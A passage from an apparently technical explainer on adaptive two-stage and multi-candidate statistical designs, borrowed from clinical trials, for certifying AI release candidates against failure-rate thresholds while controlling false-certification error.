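$$P(p_1 \le u) \le u, \qquad P(p_2 \le u \mid p_1) \le u$$

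The condition on $p_2$ is called *p-clud* because, conditionally on $p_1$, $p_2$ is stochastically larger than or equal to the uniform distribution. This means that, whatever the value of $p_1$, small values of $p_2$ may be rarer than under a uniform distribution but not more common.

Exact binomial p-values meet both conditions if the items are independent. With 60 items, a borderline candidate has a 4.6% chance of getting a $p_2$ of 10% or less, because that requires no failures. The same reasoning applies to any number of items the developer picks. If the candidate is worse than borderline, small p-values are even less likely.

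The proof takes one line. The developer certifies the candidate when $p_2 \le A(p_1)$, so if the unsafe hypothesis is true,

$$P(\text{certify}) = E\big[P(p_2 \le A(p_1) \mid p_1)\big] \le E[A(p_1)] \le \int_0^1 A(u)\,du = \alpha$$

The p-clud condition gives the first inequality. The second holds because $A$ falls as $p_1$ rises, and $p_1$ tends to be at least as large as a uniform random number. The final equality holds because the developer chose $c$ to satisfy it. Neither the size of the second stage nor the developer's rule for choosing it appears in the derivation. Brannath and Fischer point out that the developer needs to specify a second stage only for the data it observed.

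That last feature made some statisticians suspicious. An error rate describes what happens over many repetitions of a procedure, and here nobody has specified what the procedure would be in most of them. In *Probabilistic Foundation of Confirmatory Adaptive Designs*, Brannath, Gutjahr and Bauer (2011) accept this criticism when the probability model is vague. They prove that error control holds, with no restriction on the adaptation rule, if a regression model describes the second-stage data given the first-stage data. For a safety test, this condition means that once the developer has settled on 60 items from the named source, a borderline candidate fails each with probability 5%, whatever the reason for choosing 60. A developer that used the first-stage transcripts to patch the candidate or pick easier items would violate the condition.

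### Changing what the test measures

Both stages have to test the same hypothesis. Koch's *Considerations behind the Reflection Paper on Confirmatory Trials with an Adaptive Design* gives an imagined example from the German drug regulator's perspective. A trial first tests a drug against angina, and 39.5% of treated patients respond, against 35.4% in the control group ($p_1 = 0.064$). The company notices a side effect and switches the second stage to sexual function, where the response rates are 48.4% and 34.8% ($p_2 = 0.056$). The product of the p-values is 0.00358, below the cutoff of 0.0038 for a 2.5% level. The arithmetic is valid, but the company has rejected only the hypothesis that the drug does nothing for either condition. It hasn't shown that the drug works for angina, or that it works for sexual function.

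A developer could make the same mistake by running chat prompts first and agent tasks second. Suppose a candidate never fails a chat prompt but fails exactly 5% of agent tasks. After 80 clean chat prompts, $p_1$ is 0.0165, and the product rule allows a second-stage p-value as high as 0.53. Thirteen clean agent tasks would then be enough for a certificate, and the candidate has a 51% chance of producing them. If the developer presented the certificate as evidence about agent tasks, the error rate would be ten times the stated one. To make a claim about agent tasks, the developer has to draw agent tasks in both stages.

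### The cost of rare failures

Conservative p-values keep the error rate below 5%, but with a small first stage they keep it much lower than necessary. A 40-item stage can never give a p-value under 12.9%, so the highest values of the conditional error function are never used. If the developer multiplies each second-stage significance level by a borderline candidate's chance of reaching it and adds the results, the total is 2.1% under both the product rule and the equal-weight inverse normal rule. The false certification rate can't exceed 2.1%, however the second stage is redesigned. The developer therefore leaves more than half of its error allowance unused and has to run extra items to compensate.

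Grayling and Mander (2019), in *Re-formulating Gehan's design as a flexible two-stage single-arm trial*, work on a closely related problem: cancer trials without a control group, in which doctors count the patients whose tumours respond. Instead of starting from a formula for continuous p-values, they use a *discrete conditional error function*, which assigns a second-stage level $D(x_1)$ directly to each possible first-stage count $x_1$. In the running example, $x_1$ would be the number of failures in the 40 items, and the levels would have to satisfy

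$$\sum_{x_1=0}^{40} D(x_1)\,P(x_1) \le \alpha$$

where $P(x_1)$ is the chance of $x_1$ failures for a borderline candidate. Many sets of levels satisfy this, and Grayling and Mander search by computer for the set that gives the trial the most power. In a safety test the levels should also fall as failures rise, so that the bound covers candidates worse than borderline.

Müller and Schäfer offered an easier way to find good levels in the early 2000s, when they showed how to change an ordinary fixed test partway through. The experimenter stops at any point and, given the data so far, calculates the chance that the original test would reject a true null hypothesis. That chance becomes the level for a new design.

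Suppose the developer planned a test of 93 items with one failure allowed. If a borderline candidate has no failures in the first 40 items, it would pass the original test by failing at most one of the remaining 53, which has probability 25.0%. After one failure in the first 40, it would have to pass all 53, which has probability 6.6%. After two or more failures, it could no longer pass. The average of these probabilities, weighted by how often a borderline candidate reaches each situation, is the original test's level of 5.0%.

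The table compares the three approaches. Each cell gives the level left for the second stage and, in brackets, the number of clean items then needed for a certificate.

| Failures in the first 40 items | $p_1$ | Product rule | Equal-weight inverse normal rule | Levels from a planned 93-item test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.129 | 6.8% (53) | 11.6% (42) | 25.0% (28) |
| 1 | 0.399 | 2.2% (75) | 1.9% (78) | 6.6% (53) |
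| 2 | 0.677 | 1.3% (85) | 0.27% (116) | 0 (no certificate) |
| 3 | 0.862 | 1.0% (90) | 0.03% (157) | 0 (no certificate) |

After a clean first stage, a developer using levels from the 93-item plan needs 28 more clean items, or 68 in all. Under the product rule it would need 93 in all, however it divided them between the stages. The choice of rule can also change the verdict. One failure in 60 second-stage items gives $p_2 = 0.192$, which fails under both standard formulas but is below the 25.0% level from the 93-item plan, so a developer using that plan would certify the candidate. The developer must commit to the plan before the first item, because picking the most favourable column after seeing the results would again mean choosing among several tests.

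The same calculation shows why adding the 34 extra items was invalid. That developer had planned a test of 59 items with no failures allowed. Once one item failed, the original test could no longer certify the candidate, so the conditional error was zero and no further batch of any size could be valid.

Tests that use levels of this kind are still combination tests. Brannath and Fischer cite earlier proofs that every adaptive two-stage design based on stagewise p-values can be written as a combination test.

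### Stopping after the first stage

The developer may also want to be able to finish after the first stage. It then sets two bounds in advance. It certifies the candidate at once if $p_1 \le \alpha_1$, gives up if $p_1 > \alpha_0$, and continues only in between. For the product rule the bounds must satisfy

$$\alpha_1 + c\,(\ln\alpha_0 - \ln\alpha_1) = \alpha$$

The term $\alpha_1$ is the share of the error allowed for early certificates, and the rest is the area under $c/p_1$ between $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_0$. With $c = 0.0087$ and $\alpha_0 = 0.5$, the developer can certify early if $p_1 \le 0.0233$. Hellmich's *Flexible designs of clinical trials* gives an equivalent early bound of 0.0102 for a 2.5% level. At a 5% threshold, no result on 40 items can give a $p_1$ as low as 0.0233, and the developer needs at least 74 items in the first stage for a realistic chance of an early certificate.

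The upper bound matters more in the running example, because without it the second stage alone can earn a certificate. No p-value exceeds 1, so $p_2 \le 0.0087$ satisfies the product rule whatever the first-stage result. A candidate that failed all 40 first-stage items could still be certified by passing 93 new ones. A borderline candidate would rarely do that, so the 5% limit holds, but 40 failures in 133 items are not credible evidence of safety. With $\alpha_0 = 0.5$, the developer drops any candidate with two or more failures in the first 40 items.

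Stopping early after a poor first stage also lowers the chance of false certification, which allows a looser cutoff. If the developer always stops when $p_1$ exceeds 0.5 and never certifies after the first stage alone, it can raise the product cutoff from 0.0087 to 0.0102 and complete the certificate with 50 clean items instead of 53. The stopping rule is then binding, so a developer that continues when the rule says to stop loses the 5% guarantee.

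*Adaptive sample size calculations in group sequential trials* (Lehmacher and Wassmer, 1999) takes its bounds for the inverse normal rule from classical *group sequential* tests, which allow planned looks at accumulating data but no other changes. With two equally weighted stages at the 5% level, Pocock's bounds require a score of 1.875 at either look. The O'Brien-Fleming bounds require 2.373 at the first look and 1.678 at the second, so early certificates are rare but the final bound is only slightly higher than for a single test. The combined score of 1.99 from 40 and then 60 clean items would pass under either pair of bounds.

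### Why the weights cannot follow the sample sizes

The natural weight for each stage in the inverse normal rule is the square root of its planned share of the items. A developer that plans 40 items and then 60 would use $\sqrt{0.4}$ and $\sqrt{0.6}$. If it later decides on 200 items for the second stage, it has to keep the original weights, even though each second-stage item then counts for less than each first-stage item.

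To see why, suppose the developer puts all the weight on the first stage when $p_1$ is 5% or less, and otherwise puts all of it on the second. A borderline candidate then has two chances to pass, and with continuous p-values the false certification rate is $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.05$, or 9.75%. Weights that follow the realised sample sizes allow a milder version of this, because the developer can keep most of the weight on a lucky first stage by running a small second stage, or reduce the weight of an unlucky one by running a large second stage.

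Graf, Bauer and colleagues (2014), in *Maximum type 1 error rate inflation in multiarmed clinical trials*, report worst-case error rates for comparing a treatment with a control group. If the experimenter always chooses the second-stage size that maximises the error, then applies the ordinary test to the pooled data, a nominal 5% error rate becomes 11%. If the experimenter can also change the two groups' sizes separately, the rate can reach 19%. A developer comparing a candidate with its deployed model can adjust the same two sizes. These figures assume no limit on the second-stage size, and ordinary decisions would raise the error rate less. Vandemeulebroecke cites a result by Chen and colleagues that, for normally distributed data, the ordinary test stays valid if the experimenter only ever enlarges the sample, and does so only when the conditional power is at least 50%. But a developer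 relying on this result has to obey the restriction every time, whereas fixed weights keep the test valid whatever the developer decides.

With more than two stages, the weight of a later stage can depend on earlier results. *Familywise error rate control for block response-adaptive randomization* describes such designs, in which the experimenter must set that weight before the stage begins and the squared weights must never add up to more than 1.

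### How the method developed

According to Vandemeulebroecke, researchers were already changing trials partway through in the 1980s, often without accounting for the effect on their conclusions. Group sequential designs gave them a rigorous way to stop early but not to change anything else. In 1989, Peter Bauer applied an idea from meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies, to the stages of a single study. Bauer and Köhne's 1994 paper, which Koch calls a landmark, developed the product test with early stopping. A year later, Proschan and Hunsberger used conditional error functions to extend studies whose early results looked promising.

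Lehmacher and Wassmer's inverse normal rule followed in 1999. Vandemeulebroecke says that practitioners now mostly use this rule, partly because standard group sequential software can handle it. Jobjörnsson and colleagues applied the method outside medicine, to economic experiments on charitable giving and farm management, and found in simulations that it could raise power without enlarging the total sample. Safety testing of AI models would be another such application, though much of this literature relies on normal approximations, which work poorly for rare failures.

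### Does the test throw information away?

Tsiatis and Mehta (2003), in *On the inefficiency of the adaptive design for monitoring clinical trials*, argued that designs of this kind waste data. They showed that a standard group sequential test based on the likelihood ratio can always do better. The waste comes from ignoring *sufficiency*. If items are independent and come from one source, the total number of failures contains all the information in the results about the failure rate, so the timing of the failures should not matter.

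In a combination test, the stage in which a failure occurs can change the result. Suppose the developer uses the product rule, with 40 items in the first stage and 80 in the second, and the candidate fails once. The product of the two stages' p-values is 0.0066 if the failure came in the first stage, which earns the candidate a certificate, and 0.0111 if it came in the second, which does not. An ordinary fixed test would certify the candidate in either case, because one failure in 120 items gives a p-value of 1.6%.

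Burman and Lisovskaja (2010), in *The dual test*, add that a combination test can "prove" that a treatment works when its average effect is negative. In safety testing, the equivalent would be the certificate after 40 failures in 133 items. They propose requiring significance from both the combination test and the ordinary test that ignores the adaptations. The added requirement cannot raise the error rate, and they find no loss of power for many design changes. A developer could easily adopt this requirement, since the developer would compute the pooled p-value anyway.

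Defenders of the method reply that the comparison gives the rival test an advantage. A group sequential test is efficient if the experimenter keeps to its plan, but the developer wanted the freedom to depart from one. Vandemeulebroecke notes that with normally distributed data and natural weights, the inverse normal rule is identical to the group sequential test if nothing changes, so the experimenter loses efficiency only when it uses the freedom. This reply is weaker for rare failures. If the developer plans 40 and then 60 items, changes nothing, and sees its only failure in the second stage, the ordinary test on 100 items gives a p-value of 3.7% while the inverse normal rule with natural weights gives 8.2%, so the developer loses efficiency without using the freedom. Müller and Schäfer's approach avoids this loss, because a developer that changes nothing completes its original test.

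An experimenter can also keep the efficient statistic after a change of plan. *Efficient adaptive designs with mid-course sample size adjustment in clinical trials* (2011) proposes using the statistic's true distribution, which is no longer normal after the change. Calculating that distribution requires knowing how the sample size would have changed after every possible first-stage result. *A Practical Guide to Optimal Adaptive Two‐Stage Designs for Various Endpoint Types* builds this into the plan by writing the second-stage size and critical value as functions of the first-stage result. A developer that can state such functions in advance should probably do so, because it can then choose the ones that need the fewest items. The combination test suits a developer that expects to learn something from the first 40 transcripts that it could not have put into a formula.

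## Certifying one of several candidates

Suppose the developer runs the 40 first-stage items on each of three candidates. A fails none of them, B fails one and C fails four, which gives p-values of 0.1285, 0.399 and 0.952. The developer drops B and C and runs all the second-stage items on A.

An evaluator that picked candidate A for its good results can't then test A as if it had been the only candidate. Trial statisticians usually correct for this selection with *closed testing*, which *Seamless phase II/III clinical trials using early outcomes* (2019) traces to a 1976 paper by Marcus and colleagues.

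### Joint hypotheses

A *joint hypothesis* is the claim that every candidate in a group is unsafe. AB, for example, is the claim that A and B are both unsafe, whether or not C is. Three candidates give seven joint hypotheses, counting the single ones: A, B, C, AB, AC, BC and ABC. The developer tests each at the 5% level and certifies A only if it rejects all four that contain A.

This limits the familywise error rate because the developer has a test for every group of candidates, including the group of all the unsafe ones, even though it doesn't know which candidates those are. To certify any unsafe candidate, it has to reject every joint hypothesis containing that candidate, including the one for the whole unsafe group. That hypothesis is true, so the developer rejects it at most 5% of the time. The chance of one or more false certifications is therefore at most 5%, whichever candidates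 are unsafe.

Magirr, Jaki and colleagues (2013) point out in *Simultaneous confidence intervals that are compatible with closed testing in adaptive designs* that it is often easy to find a valid test for each joint hypothesis but hard to check the familywise error rate directly. The number of hypotheses grows quickly (31 for five candidates and 1,023 for ten), but a computer can handle that. The guarantee covers only candidates on the developer's list, and it applies across all repetitions of the procedure, not only those in which A comes out best.

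### A, B and C in two stages

The developer needs a first-stage and a second-stage p-value for each joint hypothesis. The simplest choice is the Bonferroni p-value, which is the smallest p-value in the group multiplied by the number of members, capped at 1. For ABC in the first stage, this is 3 × 0.1285, or 0.3855.

B and C have no second-stage results, but they stay in the joint hypotheses. Magirr and colleagues compute the second-stage p-value of a joint hypothesis from the candidates in it that continue to the second stage. This is valid because if ABC is true then A is unsafe, so a small second-stage p-value for A is also evidence against ABC. If none of the candidates in a joint hypothesis continues, its second-stage p-value is 1. The developer then combines the first-stage and second-stage p-values for each joint hypothesis with the product rule and rejects the hypothesis if the product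 is at most 0.0087.

| Joint hypothesis | First-stage p-value | Product after 60 clean items for A | Product after 74 clean items for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1285 | 0.00592 | 0.00289 |
| AB | 0.2570 | 0.0118 | 0.00577 |
| AC | 0.2570 | 0.0118 | 0.00577 |
| ABC | 0.3855 | 0.0178 | 0.00866 |
| B | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| C | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| BC | 0.798 | 0.798 | 0.798 |

Sixty clean items would have certified A if the developer had tested it alone. Here they are enough to reject A but not AB, AC or ABC. The developer needs 74 clean items to reject all four, compared with 53 for a candidate tested alone. The increase is larger with the equal-weight inverse normal rule, from 42 to 76.

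Under the product rule, a candidate with a second-stage p-value of 1 can sometimes still be certified. If the first stage had 93 or more items, a dropped candidate with a perfect record could have a first-stage p-value below the 0.0087 threshold. Jobjörnsson and colleagues assume that a dropped hypothesis can never be rejected. This assumption can only lower the error rate, and a developer could adopt it as a rule.

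Results from dropped candidates can also help the remaining one pass. In an illustrative trial from Magirr and colleagues, 22%, 30% and 36% of patients respond to treatments A, B and C in the first stage, and 21% respond to a placebo. The experimenter drops A because it barely works and C, the best of the three, because of safety concerns. B continues alone and is approved. C's strong first-stage result still counts as evidence against every joint hypothesis that contains C, so B needs weaker second-stage results to reject those hypotheses. The same would apply if a developer dropped its best candidate because it was too expensive to run.

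### Is the price worth paying?

With 74 second-stage items, the combination test uses 194 items in total, 34 more than a fixed plan that gives each candidate a third of the 5%. The fixed plan takes 80 clean items per candidate, but B and C can no longer pass once they have failed an item. The developer can stop testing them at that point without changing any verdict, and A needs only 40 more clean items, which brings the total to 160. The combination test would save 46 items only if the fixed plan tested all three candidates on the full 80 items, or 240 in all.

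The combination test requires more items, but it lets the developer choose the second stage after seeing the first. For example, the developer could run 112 items and allow one failure. A candidate with a true failure rate of 1% passes that test 69% of the time, compared with 48% for a test of 74 items with no failures allowed. The same candidate would get through the fixed plan's remaining 40 items without a failure 67% of the time. A developer that has only three candidates and doesn't want to change the design is better off with the fixed plan.

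If both A and B continue, the second-stage p-values for AB and ABC are doubled. This raises the number of clean items A needs again, to 88, unless B does even better.

The early results must also predict the final outcome well. Jennison, Jenkins and Stone (2019), in *Designing an adaptive trial with treatment selection and a survival endpoint*, simulated a cancer trial that chooses between two treatments halfway through, based on how long patients live before their disease gets worse. A non-adaptive trial with the same number of patients picked the better treatment and showed that it worked in 78% of simulations. The adaptive trial did so in 82% when the early measure was informative, but in only 74% when the measure was less informative and there was less data on it.

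Testing each candidate on 40 items is a moderately good way to tell which is better. If one candidate fails 1% of items and another fails 5%, and their results are independent, the better one has fewer failures 76% of the time. They tie 18% of the time, and the worse one has fewer failures the remaining 6% of the time.

### Using the error allowance of dropped candidates

The product rule causes much of the extra testing, and the developer can avoid some of it by extending Müller and Schäfer's method to joint hypotheses. The developer plans an ordinary Bonferroni test for each joint hypothesis. The level left for the second stage is the sum of the remaining chances that each candidate in the hypothesis would pass if it were borderline.

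For ABC, the plan might be 119 items per candidate with one failure allowed, since a borderline candidate passes that test 1.6% of the time. After a clean first stage, A would pass by failing at most one of the remaining 79 items, which has probability 9.0%. B, with one failure already, would have to pass all 79, which has probability 1.7%. C can no longer pass. These probabilities sum to 10.7%, and if the developer drops B, it can use the full 10.7% to test A. A then needs 44 clean items instead of 74. If the developer plans 110 items per candidate for the pairs and 93 for A alone, again with one failure allowed, the smaller joint hypotheses leave more than 10.7%, so ABC determines how many items A needs.

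Mehta, Mukhopadhyay and Posch (2025), in *Graph Based, Adaptive, Multiarm, Multiple Endpoint, Two‐Stage Designs*, compared the conditional error method with combination tests in simulated trials of four treatments, each with two outcomes. When one treatment worked and the experimenter dropped only treatments with very poor early results, the conditional error method detected at least one real effect in 70.9% of trials and the combination test in 59.0%. When only the best treatment continued, the rates were closer, at 84.6% and 81.1%. When no treatment worked, the combination test's error rate was between 1.1% and 2.3%, often well below the nominal 2.5% level.

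One reason is that the combination test can reject ABC without certifying any candidate. A might do well in the first stage and B in the second. Together, these results show that the three candidates are not all unsafe, but neither A's nor B's own results are strong enough to certify it. Statisticians say such a test lacks *consonance*. Mehta and colleagues recommend the conditional error method for future trials, but note that it is harder to extend beyond two stages.

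A developer may also want to test a candidate that does not exist yet, such as the next checkpoint. *An Adaptive Phase II Trial Design for Dose Selection and Addition* (Zehetmayer, Bofill Roig and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with a similar problem, which tests the drug oxfendazole against parasitic worms. The trial starts with a low and a medium dose because researchers have not yet established that the highest dose is safe. After six months of data, they can drop one or both doses and start the highest. They include the highest dose in the joint hypotheses from the beginning and reserve part of the error rate for it. If they drop a dose, they can transfer its remaining share of the error rate to the highest dose.

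A developer that reserves a place for a future candidate D would give each of the four candidates an error allowance of 1.25% in the joint hypothesis ABCD. If the dropped candidates leave no unused allowance for D, it needs 86 clean items, all from the second stage. If the developer patches A after reading the first-stage transcripts, the patched version is also a new candidate and needs its own reserved place.

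### Three local tests

A *local test* tests a single joint hypothesis. Bonferroni is the most cautious of the common choices. Two others can give smaller p-values if the developer knows more about how the candidates' results depend on one another.

The *Simes test* sorts the p-values in a group of $m$ candidates from smallest to largest, multiplies the $k$-th smallest by $m/k$, and takes the minimum:

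$$p_{\text{Simes}} = \min_{k}\ \frac{m}{k}\,p_{(k)}$$

For ABC, the three terms are 0.3855, 0.599 and 0.952, so the result is the same as with Bonferroni. The Simes test helps when several candidates do well. If A, B and C all had clean records, the joint p-value would be 0.1285 instead of 0.3855, and 53 second-stage items would again be enough for A.

The Simes test is valid if the p-values are independent or positively dependent in a technical sense stronger than positive correlation. Chi, Ramdas and Wang (2022), in *Multiple testing under negative dependence*, note that the test can reject too often under negative dependence, but prove that for several kinds of negative dependence the error rate exceeds the nominal level by at most a small constant factor. With no restriction on the dependence, the error rate for three candidates could in theory reach 9.2% at a nominal 5%.

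Negative dependence can plausibly arise in model testing. Chi and colleagues give sampling without replacement as one example. If a developer makes a claim about a fixed pool of items and divides that pool among its candidates, a candidate that gets the hard items leaves the easy ones for the others. A judge that marks the worst of three answers as the failure would have a similar effect.

The exact conditions under which the Simes test holds its level are still an open question. *Exact Simes inequalities for two-sided Gaussian tests* (Zhang, 2026) gives a computer-assisted proof that the test holds its 5% level for three normally distributed statistics, whatever their correlations. But the proof covers two-sided tests, while a safety certificate needs a one-sided test, and counts of rare failures are far from normally distributed.

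*Dunnett's test* uses the actual correlation between the test statistics. In a trial that compares several equally large treatment groups with one control group, that correlation is 0.5, because each comparison uses the same control patients. Jennison and colleagues found that Dunnett's test had the highest power overall, but with one effective treatment out of two, its power was only slightly higher than that of the Simes test (86% against 85%).

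A developer that compares each candidate with the same deployed model has a common control of this kind. However, the correlation of 0.5 assumes that each model gets its own independently drawn items. If the models answer the same items, the correlation also depends on how often they fail together, which the developer would have to estimate. If the developer instead compares each candidate with a fixed limit such as 5%, there is no common control, and the whole correlation is unknown.

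### Candidates that fail on the same items

Release candidates are closely related and often take the same test, so their failures are likely to coincide. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured something similar in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, with 71 models, and 42% of the time on the other, with 349 models. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, the figures would have been 33% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

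These figures describe which mistake two models make when both are wrong. For a safety test, it matters more whether they fail the same items. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven models from three families and recorded which responses were harmful. The three Gemma models each responded harmfully to between 5% and 6% of prompts. If their failures had been independent, all three would have failed on about one prompt. They all failed on at least 61, including 18 on which all seven models failed.

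Candidates from a single training run probably overlap even more. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that two models' failure rates on individual prompts correlated at 0.984 if the models shared a base model, and at 0.811 if they shared only the training data.

Choosing candidates from different families would not make them independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when 15 models estimated quantities, their errors had an average pairwise correlation of about 0.65 on measures that limit the effect of extreme values. Pairs from the same family were not clearly more correlated than other pairs. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) found that the way 38 models constructed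 their text predicted which pairs would share wrong answers, though only modestly. A developer would struggle to use such evidence to calculate the exact correlation that Dunnett's test requires.

### Why this correlation does not break the Bonferroni test

Take a joint hypothesis with $m$ members, and suppose it is true. The Bonferroni p-value is at most $u$ only if some member's own p-value is at most $u/m$. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

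$$P\Big(\min_{j} p_j \le \frac{u}{m}\Big) \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} P\Big(p_j \le \frac{u}{m}\Big) \;\le\; m\cdot\frac{u}{m} \;=\; u$$

The first inequality holds however the members' results depend on one another. It holds for three unrelated models and for three copies of the same model. The second needs only that each candidate's own p-value is valid. The same argument works in the second stage if each continuing candidate's p-value is valid given the first-stage results of *all* the candidates, including the dropped ones. The two stagewise p-values for the joint hypothesis then meet the conditions for a combination test. Correlation between candidates within a stage therefore cannot push the familywise error rate above 5%. (Dependence among one candidate's items, or between the stages, is a different matter, because it can make the individual p-values wrong.)

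This protection makes the test stricter than necessary. In the first stage, the chance that at least one of three borderline candidates has a clean record is 33.8% if they are independent and 12.9% if they behave identically, but the Bonferroni correction uses 38.6%. A developer that knew its candidates were independent could use 33.8% instead, but A would still need 72 clean items in the second stage, only two fewer than before. The reduction is large only when the candidates are nearly identical, and these three, with 0, 1 and 4 failures on the same 40 items, clearly are not.

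Bonferroni is therefore a sensible default for a developer with related candidates. The developer can compare them more fairly by giving them all the same first-stage items, without having to estimate any correlation.

### Several candidates and several hazards

Most developers test for more than one hazard. They might measure how often a model destroys data and how often it leaks private information, with a separate unsafe hypothesis for each.

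If a candidate has to pass on every hazard before release, the developer does not need to divide the 5% among the hazards. A false release can happen only if the candidate passes on a hazard for which it is unsafe, and a 5% test of that hazard already limits the chance of this. The developer can use the candidate's largest p-value across the hazards as its p-value in each stage, and run the closed test on the candidates as before. Requiring a pass on every hazard reduces power. A model that fails 1% of items on each of two hazards passes a single test requiring 59 clean items 55% of the time, but passes both tests only 31% of the time if the results are independent.

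The calculation changes if the developer wants a separate certificate for each hazard, for example because some customers care only about data loss. Any of these certificates could be false, so the familywise error rate has to cover every combination of candidate and hazard. Two candidates and two hazards give four hypotheses and 15 joint hypotheses. The developer may also consider some certificates more important than others.

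A graph can express these priorities. *Graphical approaches for the control of generalized error rates* describes each hypothesis as a point that carries part of the significance level, with arrows to other points that set where that part goes if the developer rejects the hypothesis. In *Graphical approaches for multiple comparison procedures*, Bretz, Posch and colleagues (2011) separated this weighting from the choice of local test, so a developer can use the same graph with Bonferroni, Simes or Dunnett-type tests.

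Mehta and colleagues illustrate the method with a schizophrenia trial that has two doses and two outcomes, and the same graph can be used for candidates A and B. Suppose data loss is the main hazard and leaks come second. In a single-stage test, the developer gives 2.5% to each candidate's data-loss hypothesis and nothing yet to the leak hypotheses. At that level, A needs 72 clean items on data loss. If A passes, half of its 2.5% goes to its leak hypothesis and half to B's data-loss hypothesis. A then needs 86 clean items on leaks, and B needs 65 instead of 72 on data loss. If A passes on leaks too, B's data-loss hypothesis gets the full 5%, and B needs only 59.

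The developer can extend this to two stages by computing a weighted Bonferroni p-value for each joint hypothesis in each stage. This is the smallest p-value in the group after each has been divided by its weight. Between the stages, Mehta and colleagues allow the experimenter to drop hypotheses, change sample sizes and redraw the graph, but the first-stage p-values keep their original weights. For instance, if A leaks private data in the first stage, the developer could stop testing A for leaks and put more weight on its data-loss certificate.

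## Reallocating items after every batch or every item

A developer with five candidates can reallocate items many times instead of once at the halfway point. It can run ten items, use the results to choose which candidates get the next ten, and repeat this until the budget runs out. It could even decide after every item. Statisticians call such designs response-adaptive, and *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (2026) systematically reviews the statistical tests now available for them.

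### Bandits rank models but do not certify them

Automated rules for this kind of reallocation already exist. Zouhar and colleagues list quickly choosing among checkpoints as one use for their bandit methods, and the organisers of a large 2026 machine translation competition used dynamic sampling live in their human evaluation.

The methods give more weight to the top places in the ranking. If mistakes about a model matter in proportion to one over its squared rank, the best policy is to sample each model in proportion to one over its rank. The proof assumes independent, normally distributed average scores with equal variance per item, but real scores violate these assumptions. With five candidates, the current leader would get 44% of the new items and the last candidate would get 9%. In simulations on 37 past translation campaigns, this weighting raised the average agreement with the full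 ranking from 0.924 to 0.951, where 1 is a perfect match.

Zouhar and colleagues also prove that the ranking becomes correct as the budget grows without limit, provided every model always keeps some minimum chance of being picked. The theorem gives no error rate for a finite budget. A developer that wants a certificate therefore has to add a separate test, whose validity depends partly on the allocation rule.

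### Stopping once the record looks clean

Robertson and Wason's error-inflating rule, which led to 10.4% false declarations, was to keep testing treatment 1 until its average looked good and then switch to treatment 2. In safety testing, this extreme rule would mean testing candidate A until its record looks clean and then using the remaining items on B. A developer might think this efficient, since A seems to need no more testing.

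Suppose A is borderline, and the developer computes its ordinary p-value after every item and stops at the first value of 5% or less. A's chance of being certified keeps rising, as it did for the developer that kept adding batches, from 4.85% at item 59 to 9.3% by item 124 and 10.6% by item 153.

Dividing the 5% between A and B does not solve the problem, because A's p-value is no longer valid. To pass at 2.5%, A needs 72 items with no failures, 110 with one or 142 with two. If A is borderline, it reaches one of these points 4.8% of the time, almost twice the 2.5% allowed. In Robertson and Wason's simulations, the error rate after Bonferroni correction was 5.9% with three useless treatments and 7.0% with two.

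Rules that favour the leader tend to have the opposite effect. If a borderline candidate passes its first 40 items by luck and the rule therefore gives it another 100, it will fail about five of them and lose its good record. This probably explains why ordinary tests kept their false positive rate within the nominal level under the more realistic schemes that Robertson and Wason simulated.

But not every bandit rule favours the leader. Zouhar and colleagues propose a second rule that picks the model whose next item would most increase confidence in the ranking, partly to avoid spending effort on a leader that is already far ahead. This makes sense for ranking, but like the extreme rule, it can stop testing a model whose good record is due to luck. A developer therefore can't assume that a published bandit method errs in the safe direction.

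### A fixed plan and a chain of changes

Robertson and Wason's method allows almost any reallocation while keeping the error rate fixed. Before testing starts, the experimenter writes down a hypothetical plan with fixed allocations, called the *auxiliary design*. Each time the real test departs from this plan, the experimenter reweights the coming observations so that the final statistic has the same distribution under the null hypothesis as it would have had if the test had followed the plan.

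Suppose candidate A is tested against a fixed limit of 5%, and the plan gives it 40 items, then 30, then 30. A does well in the first batch, so the developer gives it 60 items in the second. Another candidate then catches up, and A gets only 10 in the third.

| Batch | Planned items | Actual items | Weight of each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 40 | 1.00 |
| Second | 30 | 60 | 0.82 |
| Third | 30 | 10 | 1.41 |

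Each pass adds 0.05 times the item's weight to A's total, and each failure subtracts 0.95 times the weight. For a borderline candidate, the gains and losses balance on average. The total's variability depends on the sum of the squared weights, which is 100 under the plan.

After the first batch, the plan has 60 items left, and their squared weights add up to 60. The developer now wants 60 items in the second batch, and 30 are still planned for the third, so 90 items have to share the 60. Each gets a squared weight of two thirds, or a weight of 0.82. The second batch uses 40 of the 60, which leaves 20 for the third. The developer runs only 10 items in the third batch instead of 30, so each gets a squared weight of 2. The squared weights of the 110 items that A actually received add up to $40 + 40 + 20 = 100$, as planned.

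In general, if the plan has $n_k$ items in batch $k$ and $r_k$ items after it, and the developer actually runs $\tilde n_k$ items in that batch, the new weight is

$$v_k = v_{k-1}\sqrt{\frac{n_k + r_k}{\tilde n_k + r_k}}$$

The developer certifies A if A's total reaches $1.645\sqrt{100 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} = 3.585$. The developer sets each batch's weight before running the batch, using only the numbers of items, so conditional invariance holds at every change. This is true whether the change comes from a bandit algorithm, another candidate's results or something outside the test.

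The developer may choose any plan but must choose it before testing begins. A poor choice doesn't raise the error rate, though it can lower the power. If the developer has no reason to favour one candidate, Robertson and Wason suggest an equal split.

The unequal weights are hard to defend to an outsider. In the example, a failure in the third batch counts against A 1.73 times as much as a failure in the second, although the items come from the same source. Robertson and Wason mention a remedy, which is to require that the ordinary test also reject, but this reduces power somewhat.

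### Adding a control group

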